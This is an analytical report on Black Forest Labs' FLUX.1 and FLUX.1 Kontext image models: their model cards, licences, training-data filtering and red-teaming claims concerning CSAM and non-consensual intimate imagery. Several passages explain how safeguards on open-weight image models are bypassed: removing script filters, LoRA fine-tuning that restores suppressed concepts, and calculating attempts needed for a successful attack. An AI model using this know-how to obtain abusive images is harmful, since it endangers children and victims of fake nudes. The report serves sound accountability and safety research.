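# Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 and FLUX.1 Kontext: Model Cards, Licences and Safety Claims

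## What the August 2024 model cards say and leave out

FLUX.1 is a family of image generators, programs that produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. The European company Black Forest Labs released it on 1 August 2024, the same day it announced its own launch. Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann lead the company, according to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion creators launch Black Forest Labs*. In the launch post, Black Forest Labs (2024) reported $31 million in seed funding from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and credited its team with earlier work on Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image generators. The company has since released FLUX.2, FLUX 3 and, on 3 December 2026, FLUX 3.1 Image (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

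Two of the three original FLUX.1 models are free to download from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Each has a model card, a page that describes what the model does, its limits and its permitted uses. The developer writes the card and can change it at any time. The card is the obvious first place for a business, regulator or hobbyist to look for information about a model's risks.

### Three models and how people get them

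The three models are FLUX.1 [pro], FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 [schnell] (German for "fast"). Each has 12 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that determine its output. For safety, the important difference between the three is who holds the weights.

| Model | Access in August 2024 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [pro] | Through an API, from the company or its partners; no download | Commercial service |
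| FLUX.1 [dev] | Download after accepting conditions | The company's own non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | Open download | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence |

Customers use [pro] through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They send a prompt to a server and get an image back. Whoever runs the server can inspect the prompt, withhold the image, close the customer's account or later replace the model with a safer one.

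The other two, [dev] and [schnell], are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them on their own hardware. Black Forest Labs made [dev] by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and described it in the launch post as similar to [pro] in quality. The sample code on [dev]'s card produces an image in 50 steps. [schnell] needs only one to four, so it is much quicker on an ordinary computer.

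People who hold the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as images in a particular painter's style or photographs of a particular person. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and produces a small file that other people can download and load alongside the model. LoRAs are a large part of the appeal of open-weight image models, but people can also use the technique to train a model on things that its developer tried to keep out.

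The two kinds of misuse that matter most in what follows involve child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM here includes synthetic images. NCII means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without their consent. An image generator that can depict real people and nude bodies can in principle produce NCII, and a user does not need a real photograph of abuse to produce synthetic CSAM.

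### The [dev] card, item by item

Most of the [dev] card is promotion and instructions. Black Forest Labs describes the architecture in one sentence, lists five selling points, names the services that host the model and gives sample code. The card covers limits and misuse only in two short lists near the end.

The first list contains four limitations. The model cannot provide factual information and is not meant to. It "might amplify existing societal biases". It may fail to produce what the prompt describes, and its success depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. Three of these are warnings about reliability. Only the bias warning concerns harm to people, and the company does not say which biases it means, how strong they are or whether anyone measured them. The list does not cover whether the model will generate nude images of named people.

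The second list, under the heading "Out-of-Scope Use", has eight entries. Nobody may use the model or its derivatives for:

1. breaking any applicable law, local, national or international;
2. exploiting or harming minors, or attempting to, which includes soliciting, creating, acquiring or spreading "child exploitative content";
3. making or spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others;
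4. making or spreading personal information that could serve to harm someone;
5. harassing, threatening, stalking or bullying people;
6. creating "non-consensual nudity or illegal pornographic content";
7. fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations;
8. large-scale disinformation campaigns.

The heading is a little misleading. "Out of scope" suggests a task for which a tool is unsuited, such as using a kitchen scale to weigh medicine. These are prohibitions on things that the model may do quite well. (The seventh is an exception, since it has little evident bearing on a program that makes pictures.)

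Entries 2 and 6 bear directly on CSAM and NCII. Entry 2, on minors, covers acquiring and spreading material as well as making it, while entry 6, on nudity, covers only creation. Sharing a fake nude that somebody else made would therefore have to fall under the entry on harassment or the one on breaking the law, and so might making a sexual image of a colleague who is clothed in it. The list does not mention lawful pornography. Its opening words extend to "derivatives", so the prohibitions also apply to fine-tuned versions and LoRAs.

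Before downloading the files, a user has to pass a gate, a form on the page that requires a Hugging Face account and shares the user's contact information with the company. By clicking "Agree", the user accepts the non-commercial licence and "acknowledge[s]" an Acceptable Use Policy. The gate was there from the start. A mirror site holds a copy of the first card that Black Forest Labs (2024) published, which already includes the gate text and has a time stamp corresponding to the evening of 1 August in Europe.

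At least some users acknowledged the acceptable use policy without being able to open it from the page that asked them to. One user, AmenoSW, complained in *Oversight Issue* that the link returned an access error, so people had to accept the policy before they could read it. Another user reported the same error in the forum thread *Problem viewing Flux acceptable use policy* and noted that the licence opened normally. The file may have been missing. The gate links to a file named POLICY.md, but in October 2025 the public file list of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-dev* repository contained only the licence and the card, with no POLICY.md. A duplicate of the repository from late 2024, also on Hugging Face, doesn't have the file either. Black Forest Labs now has a public *Usage Policy*, last revised on 4 August 2026, which covers its FLUX models and adaptations of them.

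### The [schnell] card

On the [schnell] card, Black Forest Labs repeats the four limitations and eight prohibited uses from the [dev] card word for word and in the same order, and adds nothing further on risk. The terms differ. [schnell] comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the company describes on the card as allowing personal, scientific and commercial use, and the card has no separate licence section. Further down, the company lists the eight things the model "may not be used" for, but doesn't explain how these prohibitions bind someone who has accepted only the Apache licence.

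Black Forest Labs released [schnell] without an access gate, and the files in its *FLUX.1-schnell* repository were still open to everyone in February 2025. By May 2025 the company had added a gate that required users to give contact details and accept "the conditions", but the text didn't name a licence or policy. In its model catalogue entry *black-forest-labs-flux.1-schnell*, last updated in January 2026, Microsoft accordingly tells customers to request access on Hugging Face and wait for approval.

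The gate on [schnell] had limited effect because the Apache licence allows redistribution. In August 2026 the software company Unsloth posted an unmodified copy, Unsloth's *FLUX.1 schnell*, with the stated purpose of letting people download the model without a gate. People can now get the same weights without giving Black Forest Labs their names. The copy has the same card text, including the eight prohibitions.

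### What is missing from the [dev] card

On the [dev] card, Black Forest Labs does not say where the training images came from, how many there were, or whether it removed pornography and known abuse material before training. The omission matters beyond copyright because the training data affects what users can generate. The company later explained in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post about its newer models, that a user may draw out harmful features that a model learned directly, or combine individually lawful features into an unlawful image.

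The card also describes no safeguards, either in the model or around it. It reports no safety tests, so readers cannot tell whether anyone red-teamed the model (deliberately tried to make it produce forbidden output) or how often such attempts succeeded. Nor does it state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The company addressed these matters in 2025 on the card for its image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which shows that a model card can cover them.

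The launch post fills none of these gaps. The company mentioned safety only once, saying it hoped to "enhance trust in the safety of these models" by making them widely available. It also said it believed that wide access increases transparency. The technical passages deal with architecture and comparisons with rival generators, though in one sentence the company states that it fine-tuned the models to preserve the whole range of output they had learned in pretraining. This claim about variety neither shows nor rules out that the company also tried to suppress particular kinds of image. The company promised a more detailed technical report "in the near future".

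Black Forest Labs published a code repository, *FLUX*, alongside the models. Its front page has installation steps, a table of the three models and instructions for the API, but nothing about safety. The script for generating images, however, contained an inference filter, which is software outside the model that checks prompts, uploaded images or outputs and blocks some of them. The script passed each finished picture to a ready-made classifier, which scored it for "not safe for work" content. If the score was below 0.85, the script saved the picture. Otherwise it discarded the picture and printed a notice. It also wrote "AI generated" into the metadata of each saved file. A line of code that would have added a watermark to the image was switched off.

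So the company had taken at least one precaution that neither card mentions, and the lack of any mention on the [dev] card does not prove that none existed. But the filter offered limited protection. Its single score for unsuitable content did not show whether the person in the picture was a child, was real or had consented. It also worked only for people who used that script. The sample code on the cards runs the models through Diffusers, a widely used software library, and includes no such check.

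### Forbidding a use and making it harder

Entry 6 on the [dev] card forbids using the model to make a fake nude of a classmate. If someone who has downloaded [dev] tries to do so anyway, the model processes the prompt exactly as it would if the list did not exist. Whether the image is made depends on the user's conscience or fear of consequences.

Safeguards make it harder to get a prohibited image from the model. If the developer has kept nude pictures out of the training data, the model may render the body badly. If the developer has fine-tuned the model against such requests, it may return a clothed figure, and a filter on the output may leave the user with no picture at all. Getting further takes time, skill or computing power, but with open weights it is usually possible. A user can delete a filter from a script in moments, and a LoRA can restore what the developer suppressed. Tests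 are needed to find out how much harder each safeguard makes it.

Black Forest Labs later made much the same distinction in *Capable, Open, and Safe*. It acknowledged that people can run open-weight models without appropriate safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that no developer can fully withdraw a model once copies are in circulation. It treats licence terms as one of several safeguards, alongside data filtering, fine-tuning and inference filters. For FLUX.2, it reported that fine-tuning cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). It added that the tests could not directly measure how well this reduction holds up against later fine-tuning or LoRAs. The post gives no figures for FLUX.1, and the FLUX.2 results cannot be assumed to apply to it.

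Prohibitions still give the company grounds to demand that a website take down an abusive service, and give hosts a reason to remove a LoRA made for abuse. Both depend on somebody noticing, which is more likely with a public website than with a person using a graphics card at home. Hosts can also add their own safeguards. The hosting company Replicate explains in *Safety checking* that it turns on a safety checker for images that people make on its website with Flux or fine-tuned versions of it. Replicate does this as a deployer, meaning a person or company that runs the model for itself or for others, and its checker does not cover copies of the model elsewhere.

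### The card from October 2024 to July 2026

The [dev] card has hardly changed. On 9 August 2024, Black Forest Labs accepted *Update README.md*, an edit proposed by a Hugging Face employee, sayakpaul, that added one line and removed two. The October 2024 card's four limitations, eight prohibited uses and gate were still there in the same words in July 2026, and the card still had no section on training data, safeguards, tests or remaining risk. The visible additions are instructions for running the model with various programs.

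Black Forest Labs revised the licence in the repository in the middle of 2025, around the time it was describing safeguards for Kontext, but left the older model's card as it was. The file list of October 2025 shows that the licence had last changed three months earlier and the card about a year earlier.

Less than three months after [dev]'s release, Hugging Face listed 6,168 adapters (the category that includes LoRAs) and 214 fine-tuned versions built on it, and counted 1,076,308 downloads in the previous month. By July 2026, nearly two years after the release and with FLUX.2 available, monthly downloads had fallen by about 42 percent but still totalled 619,718. The download figures come from one page and do not measure how many people use the model. They leave out copies that users obtained elsewhere or already had on their machines.

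## Checking the Kontext card's claims about training and testing

In 2025 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits images as well as generating them. A user uploads an image and types an instruction such as "Add a hat to the cat", and the model returns the image with that change. The company sells access to a [pro] version through its API and offers a [dev] version as open weights. Black Forest Labs' official repository, *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, restricts access in a similar way to the FLUX.1 [dev] repository. Unsloth's *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, an ungated copy, includes the model card, and NVIDIA repeats the card's safety passage in its documentation.

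Some safeguards on the card, such as inference filters and monitoring, depend on whoever runs the model. The claims examined here are about the model itself. They matter most for the open weights because changes made in training stay in every downloaded copy, at least until somebody retrains it.

### Why an editor raises the stakes

Making the original [dev] depict a particular private person normally meant training a LoRA on several photographs of them. Kontext needs one photograph and no training. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical report on the model, presents this as one of its main attractions. One demonstration starts with a photograph of a woman with something covering part of her face. Three typed instructions remove the object, move her to a street in Freiburg and cover the scene in snow, and she still looks like the same person.

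Black Forest Labs also used face-recognition software to measure how well the model preserves faces, comparing people before and after an edit. Kontext did better than every rival the company tested. It took three to five seconds to make an image.

The same ability makes an editor useful for producing NCII. An abuser can upload a holiday snapshot of the victim, so the safeguards have to stop the model from undressing the person in it.

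### What the company says it did to the model

Developers train an image model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large collection of captioned images. In post-training, developers adjust it with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Black Forest Labs' Kontext card includes claims about both stages.

Black Forest Labs says it filtered the pre-training data for "multiple categories" of "not safe for work" content. It does not list the categories, describe the filter, or say how many images the filter removed or missed. NVIDIA's page lists the training data's collection method, labelling method and size as "Undisclosed".

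It is also unclear when this filtering began. Batifol and colleagues report that they started with a FLUX.1 text-to-image checkpoint and trained it further on millions of examples, each pairing an original image and an instruction with the desired result. The pre-training data was therefore presumably the data used to train that checkpoint. If so, the company may already have been filtering sexual images when it built the 2024 generators, whose cards do not mention such filtering. Black Forest Labs' card for *FLUX.1-Krea-dev*, which Hugging Face lists as a derivative of the original [dev], supports this possibility. In that card, the company states that it filtered pre-training data for NSFW and "unlawful" content.

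On the Kontext card, Black Forest Labs says that it partnered with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to filter known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its *post-training* data. The IWF is a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The partnership is easy to confirm, because the IWF (2025) announced in March 2025 that the company had become a member, alongside more than 200 other organisations, and gained access to its Hash List. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and the list then held more than 2.7 million hashes of known abuse images and videos. The IWF did not say which training data the company would check against the list.

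Hash matching works well for finding abuse images that analysts have already catalogued. It cannot find new abuse material, and it does not remove lawful pictures of children or lawful pornography.

Black Forest Labs later described this work more broadly than it does on the Kontext card. Its February 2026 post on combating misuse put the IWF partnership under pre-training and described filtering known CSAM from "the training data". The card for a newer model, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, also mentions filtering known CSAM before training. These later claims may not apply to Kontext. The Kontext card's wording may be narrower because the company finished pre-training the underlying checkpoint before it had the list. It joined the IWF more than seven months after releasing the first FLUX.1 models, but it has not said that this is the reason.

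The company says that after filtering, it carried out "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts". The aim was to stop the model from producing CSAM or NCII from either a text prompt or an uploaded photograph. The company does not say which concepts it suppressed, how many rounds it ran or how the model now responds to a forbidden request.

In one sentence of the technical report, Batifol and colleagues add that their safety measures included "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training" against NCII and CSAM. A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, so the filtering is probably the data filtering described on the card. Adversarial training usually means collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them, which would fit the rounds of fine-tuning. The report does not explain either term or how well the measures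 worked. It gives much more detail about image quality, for which the team built a test set of 1,026 image-and-instruction pairs.

The company has published little about filtering since then. The European Union's AI Act requires it to publish a summary of the training data for its general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), reports more than a billion training images. On illegal content, the company says it follows "applicable laws and best practices", mentions preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and refers readers to a policy on its website.

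### How much protection filtering gives

Filtering out known abuse images does not on its own stop a model from producing new ones, because the model may still combine lawful features into an unlawful image. In *Safety by Design one year of progress*, the child-safety organisation Thorn gives the example of combining ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content, and warns that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM. To prevent such combinations, a developer has to remove at least one of the two kinds of content.

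In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses from a model trained on data with images of children filtered out. They used this harmless substitute because they could not legally or ethically generate abuse imagery.

They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images. The best one found 93.9 percent of the images that contained a child. It also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the images that did not, so a developer who used it would throw away a lot of harmless data. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6 percent that this method missed would amount to millions of pictures of children.

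The researchers then trained models from scratch on two public datasets, one with about 2.3 million images and the other with about 34 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on the full set and another on a filtered version, and paid people to judge the results. With filtering, the raters were less confident that they were looking at a child wearing glasses, and the children they did see looked seven to eight years older. But 12 attempts with ordinary prompts were still enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success on the model trained on the smaller filtered dataset, and 9 were enough on the other filtered model.

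Fine-tuning undid most of this protection. The researchers trained a LoRA for each filtered model on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on a single graphics card. An attacker then needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model, although the generated children still looked about three years older.

They also tested whether a perfect filter would work better. To simulate one, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the model could not have learned it. No prompt produced the character. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 out of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. They concluded that this kind of filtering offers limited protection when the developer keeps the weights and none when it releases them.

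These findings apply only partly to Kontext. Creţu and colleagues filtered out children, whereas Black Forest Labs describes filtering out sexual images, so the 94 percent detection rate and the numbers of attempts do not measure how well the company's filter works. The study's models were also far smaller than FLUX and had an older design, and glasses are only a rough substitute for nudity. The researchers chose to filter out children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define, and so harder to filter. They cite Stable Diffusion 2 as a closer precedent. Its developers removed images with high "not safe for work" scores, but other researchers later showed that it could still produce explicit pictures.

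The finding about fine-tuning is the most likely to carry over. Nothing in the Pokémon experiment depended on which concept was missing, and there is no obvious reason why a model could relearn a cartoon cat but not a nude body. But the study did not test a model that its developer had also fine-tuned to suppress a concept, as Black Forest Labs says it did with Kontext. Such fine-tuning could make relearning harder, and the company has not published any measurements of this.

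Another of the study's experiments suggests that filtering out sexual images, as the company did, is more useful than filtering out pictures of children. The researchers trained models to depict particular children, using eight photographs of each child. Filtering made no significant difference, because the photographs supplied what the filter had removed. Someone who uploads a photograph to Kontext also supplies the person, so removing pictures of children from the training data would probably do little to stop them. Removing sexual images at least limits what the model can add to the photograph.

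### What the company says about testing

Black Forest Labs reports on the Kontext card that it tested the model throughout development, both internally and through outside evaluators. The outside evaluators tested 21 checkpoints of Kontext [pro] and [dev], trying to obtain CSAM and NCII with text prompts alone and with uploaded images plus text. A final outside evaluation covered the versions the company proposed to release. The company says that both showed "very high resilience against violative inputs" and that [dev] was more resilient than "other similar open-weight models". It approved the release based on these findings.

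If the account is accurate, this was a sensible process. The evaluators tried the uploaded-photograph attack, which is the obvious way to abuse an editor, and by testing successive checkpoints they gave the company a chance to fix what they found. But the card leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to judge the result:

- the names of the evaluators;
- the number of prompts they used;
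- how often each model produced a forbidden image;
- the models that the company used for comparison.

Without a failure rate, "very high resilience" could describe a model that fails once in 20 attempts or once in 20,000. The company also does not say whether its API filters were running when the evaluators tested [pro]. If they were, the result for [pro] describes the whole service and cannot be compared directly with that for [dev], which people can run without filters.

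The company's other model cards don't clarify what the phrase means. The company also credits FLUX.1 Krea [dev] with "very high resilience", and says on that card that it made the comparison with other companies' models itself. It credits the FLUX.2 [klein] models with "high resilience". The newer models may have done worse or faced harder tests, or the company may have chosen different words for the same result.

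One outside tester, the security company ActiveFence (now called Alice), has published a case study about its work on FLUX, most recently as *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026). Its specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand to look for weaknesses, including ones involving NCII and child safety. Early checkpoints, which had not yet been safety-tuned, were susceptible to requests for sexually explicit images, NCII and "inappropriate deepfakes". Alice says Black Forest Labs used the findings when it retrained its models. In an earlier version of the page, ActiveFence also reported finding "critical risks" in every round of testing.

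The case study supports the general claim that outsiders tested FLUX models before release and found real problems. It is also marketing, written by a supplier about its own customer. Alice gives no failure rates. It also does not say which FLUX release it tested, so the case study can't be used to identify the evaluators mentioned on the Kontext card.

### The later tests of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs disclosed much more about its next generation of models. In the February 2026 post, it said it had hired an outside firm, Cinder, to red-team five open-weight FLUX.2 models at early, intermediate and final checkpoints. The testers used about 3,800 prompts, asking directly for forbidden images in some and disguising the request or building it up from harmless-looking parts in others. In the attacks with uploaded photographs, they asked the models, for example, to undress someone or make a person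 look younger.

Human labellers judged the results. They assessed potential NCII by factors such as whether the image showed a person undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model avoided a request, such as by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture, and the company used this information to improve its fine-tuning.

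The company reported that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The reduction of 77 to 98 percent mentioned earlier comes from the same evaluation.

These tests measured FLUX.2 models, not FLUX.1. The FLUX.2 models are newer, the largest has 32 billion parameters to Kontext's 12 billion, and the company describes broader filtering of their training data. The tests show that Black Forest Labs can commission and publish a reasonably detailed safety evaluation, but they do not supply the numbers missing from the Kontext card.

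Even for FLUX.2, the company published each model's failure rate only as a proportion of the rate for the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If that model failed on 80 percent of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would still fail on 8 percent. The rates are also not fully comparable, because models that could only generate or only edit images faced only one of the two types of attack.

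Cinder also did not test fine-tuned versions, so when Black Forest Labs says it expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning more difficult, that is only a prediction. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a newer open-weight model that included a version built specifically for fine-tuning, and popular tools could train LoRAs for it from the first day. Evidence on how people have misused LoRAs for FLUX.1 comes from independent researchers and reporters.

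### Why absolute failure rates matter

A large percentage reduction in forbidden outputs can still leave a model easy to abuse. Suppose an early checkpoint produces a forbidden image for 30 percent of attack prompts. A 77 percent reduction would lower that rate to 6.9 percent, and a 98 percent reduction would lower it to 0.6 percent.

Someone who fails the first time can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

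1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Creţu and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how many attempts an attacker would need. At a failure rate of 6.9 percent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99.9 percent. At 0.6 percent, it is about 45 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an attacker can learn from failed attempts, which improves the odds, and some requests may never work, however often they are repeated.

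By the same formula, an attacker might need 42 attempts at the higher rate, or 498 at the lower one, for a 95 percent chance of success. At Kontext's reported speed of three to five seconds per image, those attempts would take two to four minutes or 25 to 42 minutes respectively, though a home computer may be slower. The stronger safeguard makes abuse take roughly 12 times as long, which may put off a casual user but not a determined one.

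If the early checkpoint had failed on only 1 percent of prompts, the same two reductions would leave failure rates of 0.23 and 0.02 percent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would then be about 21 or 2 percent, instead of 99.9 or 45 percent. Readers who know only that a safeguard cut failures by 77 or 98 percent cannot tell which case applies. Black Forest Labs would have to publish how often the released version of each model failed, separately for text prompts and uploaded photographs.

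## What the licences require of people who run the models

Black Forest Labs can add safeguards around its models on its own servers. For downloaded copies, it relies on licences.

Three sets of terms cover the FLUX.1 open weights. [schnell] is licensed under Apache 2.0. The original [dev] and Kontext [dev] share Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, which the company revised in June 2025. A business that wants to build a product on either [dev] model can buy a licence under the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), which come with a general contract, the *Developer Terms of Service* (2025).

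| | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial licence | Paid self-hosting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Commercial, military, surveillance and biometric uses; breaking the law or violating other people's rights | Illegal or abusive uses; uploading people's photographs without their consent; building competing products |
| Filters or review | No duty | Compulsory since June 2025 | Compulsory |
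| Passing on copies | Allowed, with the licence and existing notices | Allowed for non-commercial purposes, with the licence and a set notice | Not allowed |
| Altered versions | Allowed, if changed files carry a notice | Allowed on the same terms, if labelled as modified and not presented as official | Allowed inside the customer's own application |
| Termination | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the software | Automatic on any breach; also on notice, or if the user sues over intellectual property in the model | The company can end the licence over a suspected breach, and the customer must then delete the model |

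### Whether the [schnell] card's prohibitions bind anyone

Apache 2.0 sets conditions on copying but lets people use the software for any purpose. Its copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. The eight forbidden uses on the [schnell] card are not part of the licence, so someone who uses [schnell] to harass a colleague may be breaking the law but is not breaching Apache 2.0.

Black Forest Labs could try to bind this person in two other ways, and neither looks strong. It later added a gate to [schnell] that asks users to accept unspecified conditions, but people who downloaded the model earlier or from a mirror never saw it. The company also declares in its Usage Policy, revised in August 2026, that anyone who uses any FLUX model agrees to the policy. But under its *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* (2026), any separate licence that applies to a model governs its use, and [schnell] has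 one.

The list on the card therefore probably doesn't bind anyone who received [schnell] under Apache 2.0 alone. Black Forest Labs seems to recognise the difference. In its February 2026 post on misuse, the company said that it releases its "most capable" open-weight models under licences that prohibit misuse and require filters, but it released the smallest FLUX.2 models, the 4-billion-parameter versions of [klein], under Apache 2.0.

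### When the duty to filter or review began

The 2024 version of the [dev] licence does not mention CSAM or NCII, which fall under its general bans on breaking the law and violating other people's rights. It also forbids users to remove the company's protections or "enable functionality disabled by" the model. A LoRA that restores nudity the developer had suppressed would arguably breach that clause. The 2024 text does not require anyone to filter or review images.

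In June 2025, Black Forest Labs added a requirement for content filters or manual review to the licence for its "FLUX.1 [dev] models", which include the 2024 generator. The company explained the change in its announcement of Kontext [dev]. The updated licence also required users to follow any applicable law on content provenance, meaning information about where an image came from.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, a later version, requires users either to maintain filters that prevent the creation and spread of unlawful or infringing content, or to make sure that output "undergoes review" before they show or send it to anyone.

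The second option, review, is much weaker. A filter can block an image before the user sees it, but review starts after the image exists, and the reviewer can be the person who typed the prompt. Someone who makes fake nudes at home and never shares them could argue that there was nothing to review, though they would still breach the separate ban on generating NCII in version 2.1.

People who downloaded [dev] before June 2025 may not have the duty. Under the 2024 text, no change to the licence is binding unless both sides sign it. The company can terminate an old licence by giving notice, then offer the new one. It has contact details for people who downloaded the model through its gated page, but not for those who got a copy elsewhere.

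### The dispute over selling images

The June 2025 revision also made it unclear whether people could sell the model's outputs. The 2024 licence barred commercial use of the model itself but let people use its outputs "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)". Dodome pointed out in *Licence v-1.1 removes "commercial outputs" line* that the revision had removed this wording. The Kontext card still stated that outputs could be used commercially "as described" in the licence, so freelancers could not tell whether they were allowed to sell an edited picture to a client.

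Another user in the thread thought commercial use of outputs was allowed, because the new text ruled out payment for use of the model, its derivatives and the filters, and outputs were none of these. But the same user noticed a clause against commercial use of "any data produced by" the model, which could easily include pictures. A mirror copy of the thread contains no answer from the company. When MichaelBarryUK asked about the same promise on a model card in *Commercial?*, a member of the company's team replied that the licence covered the matter and closed the discussion.

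Version 2.1 of the licence restores the 2024 wording that permits commercial use of outputs, along with the old ban on using them to train a competing model. Black Forest Labs kept the clause about "any data produced", but the explicit permission makes it hard to read that clause as a ban on selling pictures. Version 2.1 covers models named "FLUX.x [dev]", which seems to include FLUX.1, although the Kontext model card names the older licence.

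### The API compared with a downloaded copy

On the Kontext card, which Unsloth reproduces in full, Black Forest Labs describes much stronger protection for its API than for the open weights. The API filters check text prompts, uploaded images and finished images. Hive, an outside supplier, provides the CSAM and NCII filters, which developers who use the API cannot adjust or remove. Developers can adjust the company's own filters for other material, such as gore.

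The API also attaches signed metadata to each image, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Other software can use the metadata to confirm that a FLUX model made the image. The company monitors use of the API and may ban developers who "intentionally and repeatedly" break its rules. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) also require developers to screen what their own users submit.

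A downloaded copy of Kontext [dev] has none of the API's checks built in. Black Forest Labs offers a filter in its code repository, but the deployer has to install the repository and add about ten lines of code that pass each finished image to the filter. If the filter flags an image, the program stops with a message to try another prompt or picture. The model card's basic editing example works without those lines, so a deployer who leaves them out gets every image and no warning. The sample check covers only the finished image, while the API also checks the prompt and the upload.

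Adding provenance data is also up to the deployer. Black Forest Labs said in the February 2026 post that its open-weight repositories link to C2PA to help developers add this metadata.

### The promise of random checks

Black Forest Labs says on the Kontext card that it "may approach known deployers" at random to verify that they filter or review images. It says the same on the card for FLUX.1 Krea [dev]. This doesn't commit the company to any checks, and it covers only deployers the company can identify, such as paying customers and public websites.

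The contracts do little to support such checks. Under the developer terms, Black Forest Labs can have an accountant inspect a paying customer's books, but only to verify the fees. Neither those terms nor the non-commercial licence gives it a right to inspect filters. If a non-commercial deployer refused to cooperate, the company could terminate the licence by notice, but would then have to find out whether the deployer had stopped using the model.

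There appears to be no public record of a completed check, or of Black Forest Labs ending a licence because a deployer had no filter. The February 2026 post mentions takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse the models, and possible bans for individual users. The company gave no figures or examples for either, though it may have enforced its terms privately.

### A hobbyist with [schnell]

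A hobbyist who downloads [schnell] to make posters accepts Apache 2.0 and, if she downloads it through the official gate, some unnamed "conditions". The licence requires nothing more of her if she only runs the model. If she publishes a fine-tuned version, she has to include the licence and mark the files she changed.

She can sell her posters or open a paid website where other people make their own. No contract requires her to install a filter in either case, so Black Forest Labs would have no filter requirement to check her compliance with.

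### A company selling a service built on Kontext [dev]

A company that sells photo editing with Kontext [dev] needs a paid licence, because the free one rules out commercial use. The free licence also excludes "direct interactions with" end users, so even a free public website would probably need the paid one. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) lists the paid licence at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image. A service that makes 150,000 images a month would pay $1,499.

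In return, the company agrees to the self-hosting terms, the developer terms and the Usage Policy. It must:

- filter the images or review them before they go out;
- hold its own customers to equally protective rules, and cut off any it knows to be breaking them;
- take responsibility for uploaded photographs, which need the consent of the people in them;
- report usage data, such as the number of images it makes.

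It may not offer the model to other businesses through an API.

If the company switched off its filter, Black Forest Labs might not notice, because it could not tell from the number of images. A victim, customer or reporter might well notice, since the service is public. Black Forest Labs also reserves the right to require customers to use a filter it provides or endorses. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) limit this to "reasonable" filters for customers in the EU. A random check could reach a paying company, because Black Forest Labs knows that it runs the model, but a competitor that runs the model without paying would be harder to find.

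### A user of Unsloth's ungated copy

Finally, suppose a student downloads Kontext [dev] from Unsloth. Unsloth states on the page that the original terms apply unchanged, and points to the licence and notice files that anyone who passes on the model must include. The student can download the weights without opening either file, clicking "Agree" or giving Black Forest Labs his contact details.

In the model card on the same page, the company states that developers and users "must consent to these conditions to access the FLUX Kontext models". The student's download shows that people can obtain the model without consenting.

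Black Forest Labs could answer that the student consented by downloading. Both the 2024 licence and version 2.1 treat a download as agreement, and give no rights to anyone who does not agree. He would then have the same duties as someone who clicked the button, including the duty to filter or review. A court might ask how clearly the page showed him the terms.

In practice, someone running the models could ignore all of the licence requirements. Black Forest Labs would probably learn of a breach only if that person published something and somebody traced it back to them.

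### Newer licences

Version 2.1 of the non-commercial licence, which came with the FLUX.2 models, is more explicit than the 2024 text. Black Forest Labs now names CSAM and NCII among the forbidden outputs. Where the law requires it, users must disclose that AI made or altered an image. They must also compensate the company for claims that arise from their failure to install a filter. According to the European Open Source AI Index (2026), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, has not approved the licence for FLUX.2 [dev].

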